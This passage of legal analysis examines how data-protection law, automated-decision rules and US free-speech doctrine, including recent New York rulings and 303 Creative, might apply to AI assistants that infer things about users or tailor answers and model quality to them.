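**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see and correct the personal data a company holds about them. These rights plainly cover the notes an assistant stores about a user, including wrong guesses. They apply less clearly to an inference that exists only in a model's internal activity while it writes a reply, because the provider has no record to show or correct.

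The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives people a right to human review of many of them. European regulators have said that a personal price could have such an effect if it were high enough to shut someone out of a product. By analogy, a security researcher might have a claim if a classifier wrongly restricted them to a weaker model, but someone who got a slightly shorter answer would not. California's privacy rules limit companies to using personal data in ways that consumers would reasonably expect. This standard is close to the FTC's test and could in principle apply to uses other than pricing.

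### Free-speech objections

In the United States, companies can challenge any of these rules under the First Amendment, and the outcome depends heavily on what the rule demands. Courts are fairly lenient towards laws that make a business disclose facts about its own products. Judge Rakoff upheld New York's pricing notice under this standard, comparing it with a rule that made restaurants print calorie counts. If a company had to disclose that a weaker model had answered a user, that notice would be at least as factual and less likely to alarm anyone.

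Laws that restrict what a business may say face a harder test. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, describes a September 2026 ruling on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Judge Valerie Caproni held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, and temporarily blocked part of a New York law that restricted landlords' use of them. She called the decision a "close call". Devlin thinks the ruling could threaten the One Fair Price Act. The same reasoning might also protect an AI assistant's product recommendations. Courts can strike down rules about data too. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that the Second Circuit, which is hearing the retailers' appeal, has struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps share customer data with restaurants.

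Answers about politics or health are not ordinary commercial speech, and the Constitution may protect them more strongly. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create messages she disagreed with. A provider could cite that case against a rule requiring its assistant to give liberals and conservatives the same facts. It would first have to show that the assistant's words are the company's speech, which a federal judge in Florida declined to accept in 2025, early in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. A provider that said it never intended its model to treat voters differently might also find it awkward to claim that the difference was a message it wanted to express.
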